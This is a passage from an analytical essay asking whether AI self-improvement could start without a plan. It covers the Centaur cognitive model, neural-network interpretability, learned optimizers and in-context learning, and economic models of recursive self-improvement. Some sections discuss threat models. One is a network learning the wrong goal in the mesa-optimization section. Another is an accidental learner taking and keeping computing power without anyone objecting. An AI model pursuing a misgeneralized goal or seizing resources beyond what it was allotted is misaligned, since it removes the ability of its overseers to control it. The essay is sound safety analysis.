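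Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some experiments that were not in its training data. In one task it had been trained on, players travel to other planets by spaceship to find treasure, and its predictions were still good for a version that replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. It also did well on a slot-machine game with three options, for which the psychological model's typical probability fell to about 38 per cent, barely better than guessing. That comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because the researchers had fitted the psychological model to a game with two options.

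Many cognitive scientists were unimpressed by Centaur. Gary Lupyan of Indiana University told The New York Times (2025) that the goal of his field is understanding, not prediction. Olivia Guest of Radboud University called prediction a red herring in this case, since Centaur was built without a theory of cognition. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues praised the collection of experiments but objected that the model has none of the basic limits of a human mind, so it behaves absurdly when given absurd instructions. Short-term memory is one of the differences, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Science* reported that Centaur could repeat up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven.

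*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes the most basic objection, that a theory has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it. Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur predicted human players' moves in simple economic games much better than an artificial player's (64 per cent right against 35 per cent), but this reflects the data they trained it on. Training it on the artificial player's moves instead might well have produced the opposite result.

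Orr and colleagues also object that the model has about 7,000 parameters for every human choice in the data. That figure is a little unfair, because the researchers adjusted only about ten parameters per choice, but Orr and colleagues' main point doesn't depend on it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly cautions that training on human choices encourages a model to reproduce human-like answers, so its success in doing so is weak evidence that it reaches them the way humans do.

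Someone who cares only about prediction might still want an explanation, as an experiment described in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* shows. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to work out the forces between the bodies, the implied law of gravity was nonsense and changed with the portion of the data they examined. The network had apparently learned many local rules instead of one general law, which its accurate predictions had not revealed.

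Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". His team had tried to use it to develop a small one. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved of them. The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people take the product with more approvals and use the best expert to break ties. The team programmed this rule and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In all of them, people had followed a better expert against the majority, so the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations.

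On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the first rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the weighted average 71.7. The weighted average, a rule that anyone can understand, matched the opaque Centaur, at least in this experiment. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites a system called GeCCo, in which a language model writes psychological theories as short, readable programs. These programs fitted human behaviour as well as Centaur did or better.

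Cognitive scientists appear to care more about explanation than machine learning researchers do. They immediately objected to the Centaur paper because it offered good predictions without a theory, and Centaur's own developers tried to turn the predictions into a theory. But they had still built an opaque model, and one of the paper's 40 authors was Griffiths, who had argued for explicit structure in 2010. Researchers have also started to use Centaur as a substitute for people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents proposed theories and tested them on 25 synthetic participants per experiment, all simulated by Centaur, before the researchers compared the theories with real human data. The researchers needed the theories to be readable, but not the models used to produce and test them.

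### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Neuroscientists say they want much the same thing. Tuckute (2024) calls a deeper mechanistic understanding of the brain a core objective of the field. But they may not have the methods to get it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the field's methods on a machine that people already understand completely.

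Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed it through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to run old video games in simulation. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviour and analysed its activity as they would a brain's.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
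|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 1,565 for none, and some for only one | There is no Donkey Kong transistor. Each does a small general job, such as part of an addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | None of those examined was directly involved in setting it |
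| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look much like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products of the calculation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real connections between regions | Some obvious connections, and what passes along them |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip carries out an instruction |

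Computer science students learn a much better explanation. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, uses its arithmetic circuits to change a few stored numbers, and repeats. None of the methods produced this explanation, although Jonas and Kording had complete data and could run any experiment they liked. They warn that a brain is not a processor, and they recorded the chip only while it was starting each game. Simpler tasks might have revealed more. Still, if these methods fail on a few thousand identical parts, researchers who want to understand a network with billions of weights may not succeed.

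Neuroscientists have done better with small networks that do one job. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from a pair of images, one for each eye. By tracing its connections, they found that it worked mainly by suppressing false matches between the two images. This algorithm, in Marr's sense of the word, was a surprise because one might have expected the network to look for true matches.

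### Understanding the training rule

Kording later suggested that his colleagues might be asking for the wrong kind of explanation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), he and Lillicrap point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although its trained weights are opaque.

They explain the difference by arguing that some knowledge can't be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no short formula captures all this. A full description of a network that knows such things will therefore be long.

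Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, just as temperature and pressure describe a gas without listing every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complicated abilities, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of early experiences. They recommend studying how the brain learns and develops, which may be much simpler. The human genome contains at most about 750 megabytes of information, much of it unrelated to the brain, whereas the weights of the model underneath Centaur take up about 140 gigabytes.

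Lillicrap and Kording's advice is sensible for neuroscience, but it lowers the standard for understanding a system, and that matters for accidental takeoff. By their standard, today's language models are already among the best-understood minds, because we know how they are trained. Someone who understands a training rule can rebuild the system and vary it, but can't necessarily predict what the trained system will do.

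### Do these preferences reach AI companies?

These ideas have reached the leaders of AI companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote his doctoral thesis on the electrical activity of neural circuits. Botvinick and Lillicrap went to work at DeepMind. Yet both companies train some of the largest opaque networks in the world.

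In a 2017 paper on neuroscience-inspired AI, written with Botvinick and two others, Hassabis explained that he wanted ideas from Marr's top two levels but judged them as an engineer would, by whether they worked. For example, DeepMind's Atari network stored its past experiences and learned from them again later, partly because animals' brains seem to replay experiences during rest. This made the network better at the games but didn't make it easier to understand.

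Researchers in the NeuroAI programme want much more of this borrowing. Anthony Zador and 26 others, including LeCun, Lillicrap and Kording, published the programme's best-known statement in 2023. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to handle the physical world as well as its living counterpart does. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. The programme includes a lot of basic research on brains, but a team could pass the test without being able to explain how its artificial animal works.

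Ankit Patel, who works in both neuroscience and machine learning, doubts that AI needs much help from brain research. In *Neuroscience → AI* (Patel 2023), a talk for the US National Academies, he told neuroscientists the "hard truth" that engineering intelligence doesn't seem to require a deep understanding of it, since more data and computing power have mostly been enough. He described incomplete theories of how networks learn as a fundamental gap in both fields, and said that even basic facts about how very shallow networks learn remain a mystery. He wanted his colleagues to work on these simple cases and leave the competition for better benchmark scores to others. Patel has a commercial interest in the subject through his company, which audits AI decisions, but his description of how companies build AI is hard to dispute.

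Kevin Miller, a neuroscientist at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful. In the National Academies' *Exploring Future Opportunities for Continued Collaboration* (2024), he stressed the importance of interpretability and suggested that researchers could use interpretable AI systems as hypotheses about the brain. This would be useful to neuroscience whether or not it changed the design of commercial models. *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence versus neuroscience* points out that the two fields mean different things by "interpretability". A neuroscientist may be satisfied if the parts of a network correspond to parts of the brain, but that wouldn't tell an engineer what the network will do next.

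The preference for explanation may also weaken inside neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that purely predictive models cannot replace explanation, but it assumes that neuroscientists will keep caring about explanation. The Transmitter's essay on AI and understanding notes that the American public gives science about 250 times as much funding as the arts, and probably not because it finds understanding beautiful. Most taxpayers will be content with opaque models if they lead to treatments for epilepsy.

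### Copying a brain without understanding it

The microprocessor simulation is a small example of how someone could copy a brain without being able to explain it. It needed only the behaviour of a single transistor and a diagram of the connections, and it could run Donkey Kong even if its user didn't know what an adding circuit was. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues did something similar with more than 125,000 fruit fly neurons. Using the wiring diagram and very simple artificial neurons, they predicted which cells take part in feeding, and experiments on real flies largely agreed. Copying a human brain this way would be a very deliberate project, and it is a long way off because the brain has about 86 billion neurons and nobody has its wiring diagram.

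A more accidental route came up in MIRI's 2013 conversation. Amodei asked Yudkowsky to imagine that Google had built a vision system as good as a person's. Yudkowsky asked whether it worked like the brain. He found it very plausible that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does more or less the same thing everywhere, so a system that had learned to see as humans do would be much more likely to succeed at other tasks. Amodei replied that in practice nobody would know how closely the system matched human vision until they tried it on something else. A team that wanted only better vision could therefore build a general learning method and find out afterwards.

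Lillicrap and Kording's programme would make this easier if it succeeded. A learning rule for the brain might be short enough to print in a journal, and anyone with enough computing power could then run it. The neuroscientists who found it would have the explanation they wanted, but the systems other people trained with it could be as opaque as today's. Such a system might learn as well as a person and still be no better at redesigning itself than people are at redesigning their own brains, so it would not be a takeoff by itself. But the scientists' preference for explanations would have done little to prevent a takeoff.

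## Can ordinary training produce a learner that nobody designed?

The vision team in Amodei's example would have discovered a general learning method by accident, but they would still have written it themselves. In scenario A, the method forms in the weights during training without anyone writing it.

Training has already produced learners that nobody designed, on a modest scale. They keep learning after their weights are frozen, using procedures that no programmer wrote. None of them has improved itself, and knowing how they work helps in judging how far they are from doing so.

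### The trainer and the trained network

A learned optimizer is a trained network that runs a search or learning procedure nobody programmed. This procedure is separate from the training program, which changes the network's weights, often over weeks, and then stops. The network's own procedure runs whenever somebody uses the network, without changing the weights.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual terms for this distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training program the base optimizer, and a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer. By their definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did all the searching.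 A network that learned from examples without searching would also fail this test, though it would still be a learner that nobody designed.

Training on a game as simple as noughts and crosses gives no advantage to such a learner, but training on mazes could. A procedure for finding paths solves every maze, while a list of turns solves only one. For a long enough maze, the procedure may even be shorter than the list.

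Hubinger and colleagues put the argument into a small model. Suppose training has P units of effort to spend, and the network will meet N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Let x be the amount of searching the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the effort it takes to train that ability into it. The total effort that goes into each situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

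A learned optimizer helps more when training is more varied. Training has to divide the effort left after building the search among all N situations, while the network can use its full search in each one. Suppose P is 1,000 units, and building a search worth 10 units in each situation takes 500 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, building the search lowers the total for each from 100 units to 60. With 100 kinds, it raises the total from 10 to 15.

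In the model, training finds whatever works best, but real training may not. It moves in small steps, and half a search procedure may be no better than none, so training may never reach a whole one. Hubinger and colleagues also expected a network to have little room for searching if it must answer after a short, fixed calculation, and more if it can store intermediate results. They thought that learning to predict people might also encourage learned optimizers, because people plan, and a network that can model planning may be able to reuse that machinery to plan.

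Today's language models fit this checklist rather well. They learn from human writing on every subject, and they can keep intermediate results in their chains of thought. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could make learned optimizers less likely by training many separate systems on narrow tasks, much as Drexler proposed, but the big AI companies have mostly trained general-purpose systems instead.

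Hubinger and colleagues also worried that a network could learn the wrong goal. Suppose a network is rewarded for reaching doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and would score the same either way. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. This is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's worry about the AI that wanted smiles. The paper also supplies part of the mechanism missing from his "soup of heuristics", by suggesting that training could favour systems that plan, since planning raises their score. Hubinger and colleagues presented this as a theoretical possibility, and thought it would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

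### Learning with frozen weights

The nearest examples they could find dated from 2016. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used recurrent networks, which have a kind of short-term memory because they carry an internal state from one step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and others had shown in 2001 that such a network could learn new mathematical functions with its weights held constant. Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted to know whether such a network could also learn by trial and error.

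One of their tasks was a pair of slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The network played each pair 100 times before moving to another. On each play, its input included which machine it had just used, whether that machine had paid, and how many plays had gone by. After 20,000 pairs, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 new pairs.

The network still learned which machine was better. It lost less money than two standard methods that statisticians had designed for such problems, though more than the Gittins index, the best possible method in this case. When the researchers trained it without the information about payouts, it did no better than chance, so it had been learning from them. The scores are a little inflated because they average the best five of 100 versions. Wang and colleagues stressed that the procedure inside the network can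 be very different from the one that trained it, with its own learning speed and its own way of deciding when to try something new.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) did much the same at Berkeley and OpenAI, with up to 50 slot machines. On 10 machines and 100 plays, random choices won 49.9 times on average, the Gittins index 82.8 and the network 83.5. On 50 machines and 500 plays, the network won only 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, and it caught up. The network could therefore hold a better procedure than trial-and-error training had found. This somewhat supports the view that training will often miss a good learner even when one would fit in the weights.

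Nobody programmed these networks to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the pressure to explore is implicit, because a network trained to maximize its total reward over a series of attempts does better if it quickly identifies what kind of problem it faces.

These experiments show that a learner can form in the weights without anyone writing it. Because both teams arranged the tasks, inputs and rewards to produce a learner, the experiments don't show that one can form unintentionally.

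### GPT-3

The language model GPT-3 is a better example of an accident, though not a perfect one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained a network with 175 billion weights to predict the next word of ordinary text. The training objective did not include learning from examples, but when a user put a few dozen examples of a task into the prompt, the model could often handle new cases. For instance, it could unscramble words, or use an invented word in a sentence after seeing its definition. This ability to learn a task from examples in the input, while the weights stay fixed, is called in-context learning. Larger models improved more from the same examples.

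An earlier OpenAI model had a weak form of this ability, and Brown and colleagues, including Amodei, had guessed that it would grow with model size. Some other abilities have also grown with size, but less predictably. So the people who built GPT-3 were hoping for a learner, even though nobody designed it or trained the network specifically to have one.

They also raised a lasting doubt about whether a model that sees three English words with their French translations is learning to translate or only recognising which of its existing skills the user wants. On one test of answering questions about a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several, so most of the ability was there before the first example. Success on unfamiliar tasks, such as sorting things under made-up labels, is better evidence of learning, because the model cannot have memorised the answer.

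### A step of training inside a prompt

A network with fixed weights can still learn from its input. A recurrent network can keep a running record in its internal state. Most language models are transformers, which instead use an operation called attention to compare each position in the text with others and gather information from those that match. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that a simplified attention layer can do exactly what one step of ordinary training would do.

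Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. To solve this by training, one could start with a single weight of 0 and take half the sum of the squared errors as the score. The slope of the score is then −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4), or −10, and one step with a step size of 0.2 gives

new weight = 0 + 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

The answer to the query is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention layer can get there without any new weight. It multiplies the query by each input to see how well they match, multiplies each result by the corresponding output, adds everything up and scales the total:

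0.2 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

This is the same sum in a different order. The layer's stored weights haven't changed, and the rule "multiply by two" lasts only as long as the prompt. If the next prompt contains (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same layer answers 15.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training would actually produce such a layer. They trained a single layer on randomly generated problems of this type, with ten inputs each, and never repeated a problem. The trained layer made the same errors as one step of gradient descent, the slope-following method used above. When they blended its weights with the ones they had worked out by hand, performance stayed the same, so training had found essentially their solution. They describe such networks as mesa-optimizers, though they expected their result to explain only a limited part of how a full language model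 works. Their layer left out the softmax, a standard part of attention that turns the matches into shares that add up to one.

The example also shows how rigid such a learner can be. The step size of 0.2 is fixed in the weights and happens to be exactly right for two pairs with inputs 1 and 2. A third pair, (3, 6), fits the same rule but raises the sum in the brackets from 10 to 28. The implied weight becomes 5.6 and the answer 16.8, so an extra correct example makes the learner worse. A method that also takes account of the curvature of the score would divide 28 by the sum of the squared inputs, 14, and recover the correct weight of 2. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use this more sophisticated type of method, not gradient descent, even on simple problems like these.

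### Do language models learn this way?

A network trained on thousands of small arithmetic problems would be expected to become good at them. Language models train on natural text, and in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubted that the result carries over. They pointed out that the hand-made solution needs weights that are more than 99.99 per cent zeros in some places, while the weights of Meta's LLaMa-7B are not nearly so sparse. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that many different sets of weights give the same result, which weakens this objection.

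Their objection about order is harder to answer. Gradient descent on a batch of examples adds up the errors, so the order of the examples makes no difference, as in the sums above, but language models are sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight labelled news stories in ten different orders and found that its predictions varied in a way that training on the same stories did not reproduce, even with training methods that depend on order. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. But their tests are evidence against one procedure, and a model might run another learning procedure that depends on order.

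More recent work has not settled the question, but it makes gradient descent less likely to be the full explanation of in-context learning. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) finds that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the answer that belongs to the most similar old ones. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, a nearest-neighbour method would answer 4, while a linear model trained by gradient descent would approach 6. The same paper cites earlier evidence that surprising examples influence language models more than expected ones do, as would happen if the models were correcting errors.

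Other researchers look inside the models for the parts responsible. An attention layer consists of many units called heads. Some heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Others carry a compact description of the task to the place where the model produces its answer. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds and found that larger models rely mainly on the heads that carry task descriptions.

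Gao and Gao (2026) give the most detailed account so far in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave three language models, each with three to four billion weights, up to a dozen sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after pleasant remarks. Then they changed one sentence or swapped the labels, and moved parts of the resulting activity from one run into another to see which parts changed the answer.

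In the models studied, about twenty heads in the middle layers store, alongside each label, a record of what sort of sentence came before it. When the model reaches a new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers look for labels with a matching record and copy them. About two dozen more heads make the most recent label less likely, which stops the model from simply repeating it. This process looks like storing records and then looking them up, and no part of it looks like a step of gradient descent.

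Gao and Gao studied only the sorting of sentences into two groups, and a model may do something cleverer when it follows instructions or works through a long problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, still treats the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question. But if in-context learning typically works by looking up labels, language models contain learners that nobody designed but not learned optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense. That would make scenario A less likely to start from in-context learning, because there is no obvious way for a procedure that looks up labels to become one that redesigns itself.

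### What a self-improving learner would still need

Even on the more impressive interpretation, in which the model really does run an optimizer, it is far from improving itself. Its weights stay fixed while it learns, and what it has learned disappears with the prompt. It may adapt its behaviour to the data, but training has already fixed the rule by which it adapts. More examples don't make it a better learner either. Gao and Gao found that each label-copying head has a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching examples, so additional examples only divide it up.

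To become a self-improving system, such a learner would need at least three more things:

- persistence, so that what it learns survives the end of the prompt
- access to its own training, meaning the ability to change its weights, or the data and code that will produce its successor's weights
- gains that raise the rate of later gains, so that it gets better at improving and not just at the task

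Some researchers build systems to rewrite themselves on purpose. But parts of this list are also turning up in ordinary products, for duller reasons.

Persistence is the furthest along, because customers dislike repeating themselves. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, a set of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later prompts. Coding assistants keep similar files about the projects they work on. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues called a network that stores its state from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical". A file of notes is a crude substitute for such a network, but it also carries some information from one session to the next.

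Research on continual learning goes further than notes, which don't change a model's weights. It aims to let a model take in new information after its main training without forgetting the old. In Titans, a design that Google researchers published around the start of 2025, one part of the network keeps adjusting its own weights by gradient descent as the model reads. It was meant to help the model remember long documents. This comes close to the ability that Branwen had to treat as a later invention in his story, except that his system kept its changes permanently.

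Models also have more influence over their training than they used to. Developers commonly have a model attempt many problems, use a program to check the answers, and train the model to make its successful attempts more likely. The model's output therefore shapes its future weights, although people still choose the problems and write the checker. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI is already creating better training data for its successors in this way. They add that developers who run short of good text may get past the shortage by training on data that their systems generate.

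Having an AI work on training code is a more direct route. Conitzer got an AI to train a small language model, and an engineer at an AI company can give an assistant a similar job on a much bigger computer. Although the engineer just wants to save an afternoon of work, the assistant gets access to the process that will produce the next assistant, which no in-context learner has by itself.

Neither memory nor access guarantees that the gains will build on one another. Suppose the attention layer in the worked example could store every rule it had found, such as "multiply by two" and "multiply by five". It would answer familiar questions faster, but its ability to find new rules would not change. To become a better learner, it would have to change the value 0.2. To improve recursively, it would then have to use the better value to improve its own method further.

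An agent with notes can do a little of this. It might write down that a certain way of searching for errors works well, and so learn faster on the next project. It might even revise its own instructions about what to write down. That is closer to scenario B, the patchwork that reorganises itself, than to scenario A, and the agent's fixed weights limit how far it can go. Assistants that improve training code could go further, since a better training program may produce a successor that is better at writing training programs. At present people decide which changes to keep and when to start the next run, so the loop belongs to scenario C. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and that nobody knows at what point frictions will slow it down.

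Training has never rewarded a self-improving learner, which is another reason it has not produced one by accident. Wang and colleagues wiped the network's internal state before each new pair of slot machines. Duan and colleagues kept the state while the machines stayed the same and wiped it when they changed. In both cases, a network would have earned no extra reward for using one set of machines to become a better learner for the next. Next-word prediction has much the same effect, because the model starts every document with nothing but its weights.

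A developer could change that without thinking about self-improvement. Suppose a company wants an assistant that learns a customer's software over several months. It might train the assistant on long series of projects, let it keep its notes from one project to the next, and score it mainly on the later ones. Training would then favour assistants that put early effort into becoming better learners, and nobody would have to specify how. Such an assistant would have persistence and some reason to improve its methods, but it could improve only its notes unless the company also let it start training runs.

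## Would improvement compound without a plan?

If a company lets its AI assistants start training runs to save its engineers time, the assistants will find some improvements, and better assistants will find more. But they will find the easy improvements first, so later ones will take more work. Whether each generation of assistants arrives sooner than the last depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have a simple model for comparing the two.

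### A model of research that speeds itself up

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much a fixed set of computer chips can do with the best available programs. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of an AI system on the chips it already has. Let L stand for research labour. In the model,

growth rate of A = c × Lᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they often duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

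If a and b are both 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, so a field has to keep adding researchers to maintain its growth rate. Something like this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

AI could remove the need to hire. If AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ, so progress speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if a is less than b. The ratio a/b is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The threshold is therefore r = 1, much as k = 1 divides growth from decay in Fermi's pile.

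The table shows both cases with b set to 1. The starting point of 4.5 months comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which uses it as the time better software now takes to double training efficiency.

| | a = 1.2, so r = 1.2 | a = 0.8, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
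| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Eleventh doubling | about 5 weeks | 18 months |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into just under three years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic and point out that in finite systems, frictions usually slow it long before it approaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. An r above 1 therefore means a burst of accelerating progress, and how far it goes depends on how long r stays above 1.

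### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software improved with how fast its research effort grew. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, Erdil and colleagues found returns of about 1.25 across fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Ho and Whitfill later obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

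All of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent intervals for Ho and Whitfill's three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also describes the evidence as inconclusive, though it recommends preparing for explosive growth in software.

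Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. About 17 months after AI takes over all of the research, software would be improving ten times as fast as at the start, making a year of progress at today's pace in about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data.

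The true value of r could well be lower than these estimates. AI companies bought far more chips every year during the period the data cover, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on the extra hardware. The transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, inventions like that would help less.

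It could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as giving it better tools. They also count a cleverer AI researcher as several ordinary ones, though perhaps no number of mediocre mathematicians could replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each area, which could make their result too high or too low.

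Even the choice of A is a problem, because the estimates mostly use the computing needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing needed to use one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these effects in a model where some research tasks still need a person. In this model, research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates: the rate at which effective computing power grows, and the rate at which the limit set by human-only tasks rises as their share shrinks. If people still have to approve every experiment, for example, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for approval.

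### Experiments, computing power and time

Research labour might become very plentiful. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a full working day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and they assume that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

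But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a hundred times as many researchers may not make a hundred times as much progress if the supply of chips stays the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added this constraint to the growth model and found that the outcome depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

If labour can easily replace computing power, r above 1 is still enough for an explosion. If labour is a poor substitute, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if discoveries made later ones easier to find, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI.

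In the intermediate case, labour and experiments each account for a fixed share of research effort, and the exponent a shrinks in proportion to labour's share. With Chan and colleagues' averages, growth speeds up only if labour's share is above 72 per cent. The share may be much smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training large models, and another that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If labour's share is a third, a falls from 1.40 to 0.47 and r falls to less than half.

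That calculation is rough, because what a company spends on something is only a guide to how much it contributes. Researchers may also learn to do more with fewer experiments. They can already predict some of a large model's performance from much smaller models, and AI might improve those predictions. Whether software alone could drive a takeoff depends most on how easily labour can replace computing power, which nobody knows. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

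Time is another limit, since a large training run can take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a number similar to k that compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder research has become. If this number is 1.2 and an improvement takes three months to reach the next system, its effect needs at least about eleven months to double, even with unlimited research effort. Developers can shorten the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but it is unclear how far that can go.

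AI will also help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose a program spends an hour on one calculation and an hour on another, and AI makes the second a hundred times faster. The program still takes slightly over an hour, so its speed has not quite doubled. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve, since a calculation that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast.

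### Would an unplanned process get the chips?

These limits matter most in scenario A, in which one trained system starts improving itself. A learner that forms by accident has only the chips someone assigned to its job. It might be able to improve its notes with those, but to train a successor it would have to persuade someone to provide many more, or take them and keep using them without anyone objecting. The patchwork in scenario B has the same problem if it tries to do more than rearrange its own parts.

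In scenario C, where a research effort speeds itself up, nobody needs to steal computing power, because managers buy it for useful AI assistants and buy more as the assistants improve. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart from a later OpenAI report, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guessed that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

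A budget like this can grow without anyone deciding to begin a takeoff, because each increase only has to look worthwhile compared with the previous month's spending. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a wider loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because people have to build factories and data centres, but it gradually loosens the limit on computing power that might otherwise stop the process. Outsiders can also interfere with it. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

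### Self-improvement as a declared aim

In 2013 hardly anyone in mainstream machine learning was trying to start a self-improving process, so it was reasonable to ask whether somebody might start one by accident. Self-improvement has since become an explicit goal. Weston and Foerster (2025), writing from Meta's research laboratory, call it "a goal currently exciting the field of AI" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. The International Conference on Machine Learning held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. A start-up called Ricursive Intelligence wants AI to design the chips that will train better AI, and OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

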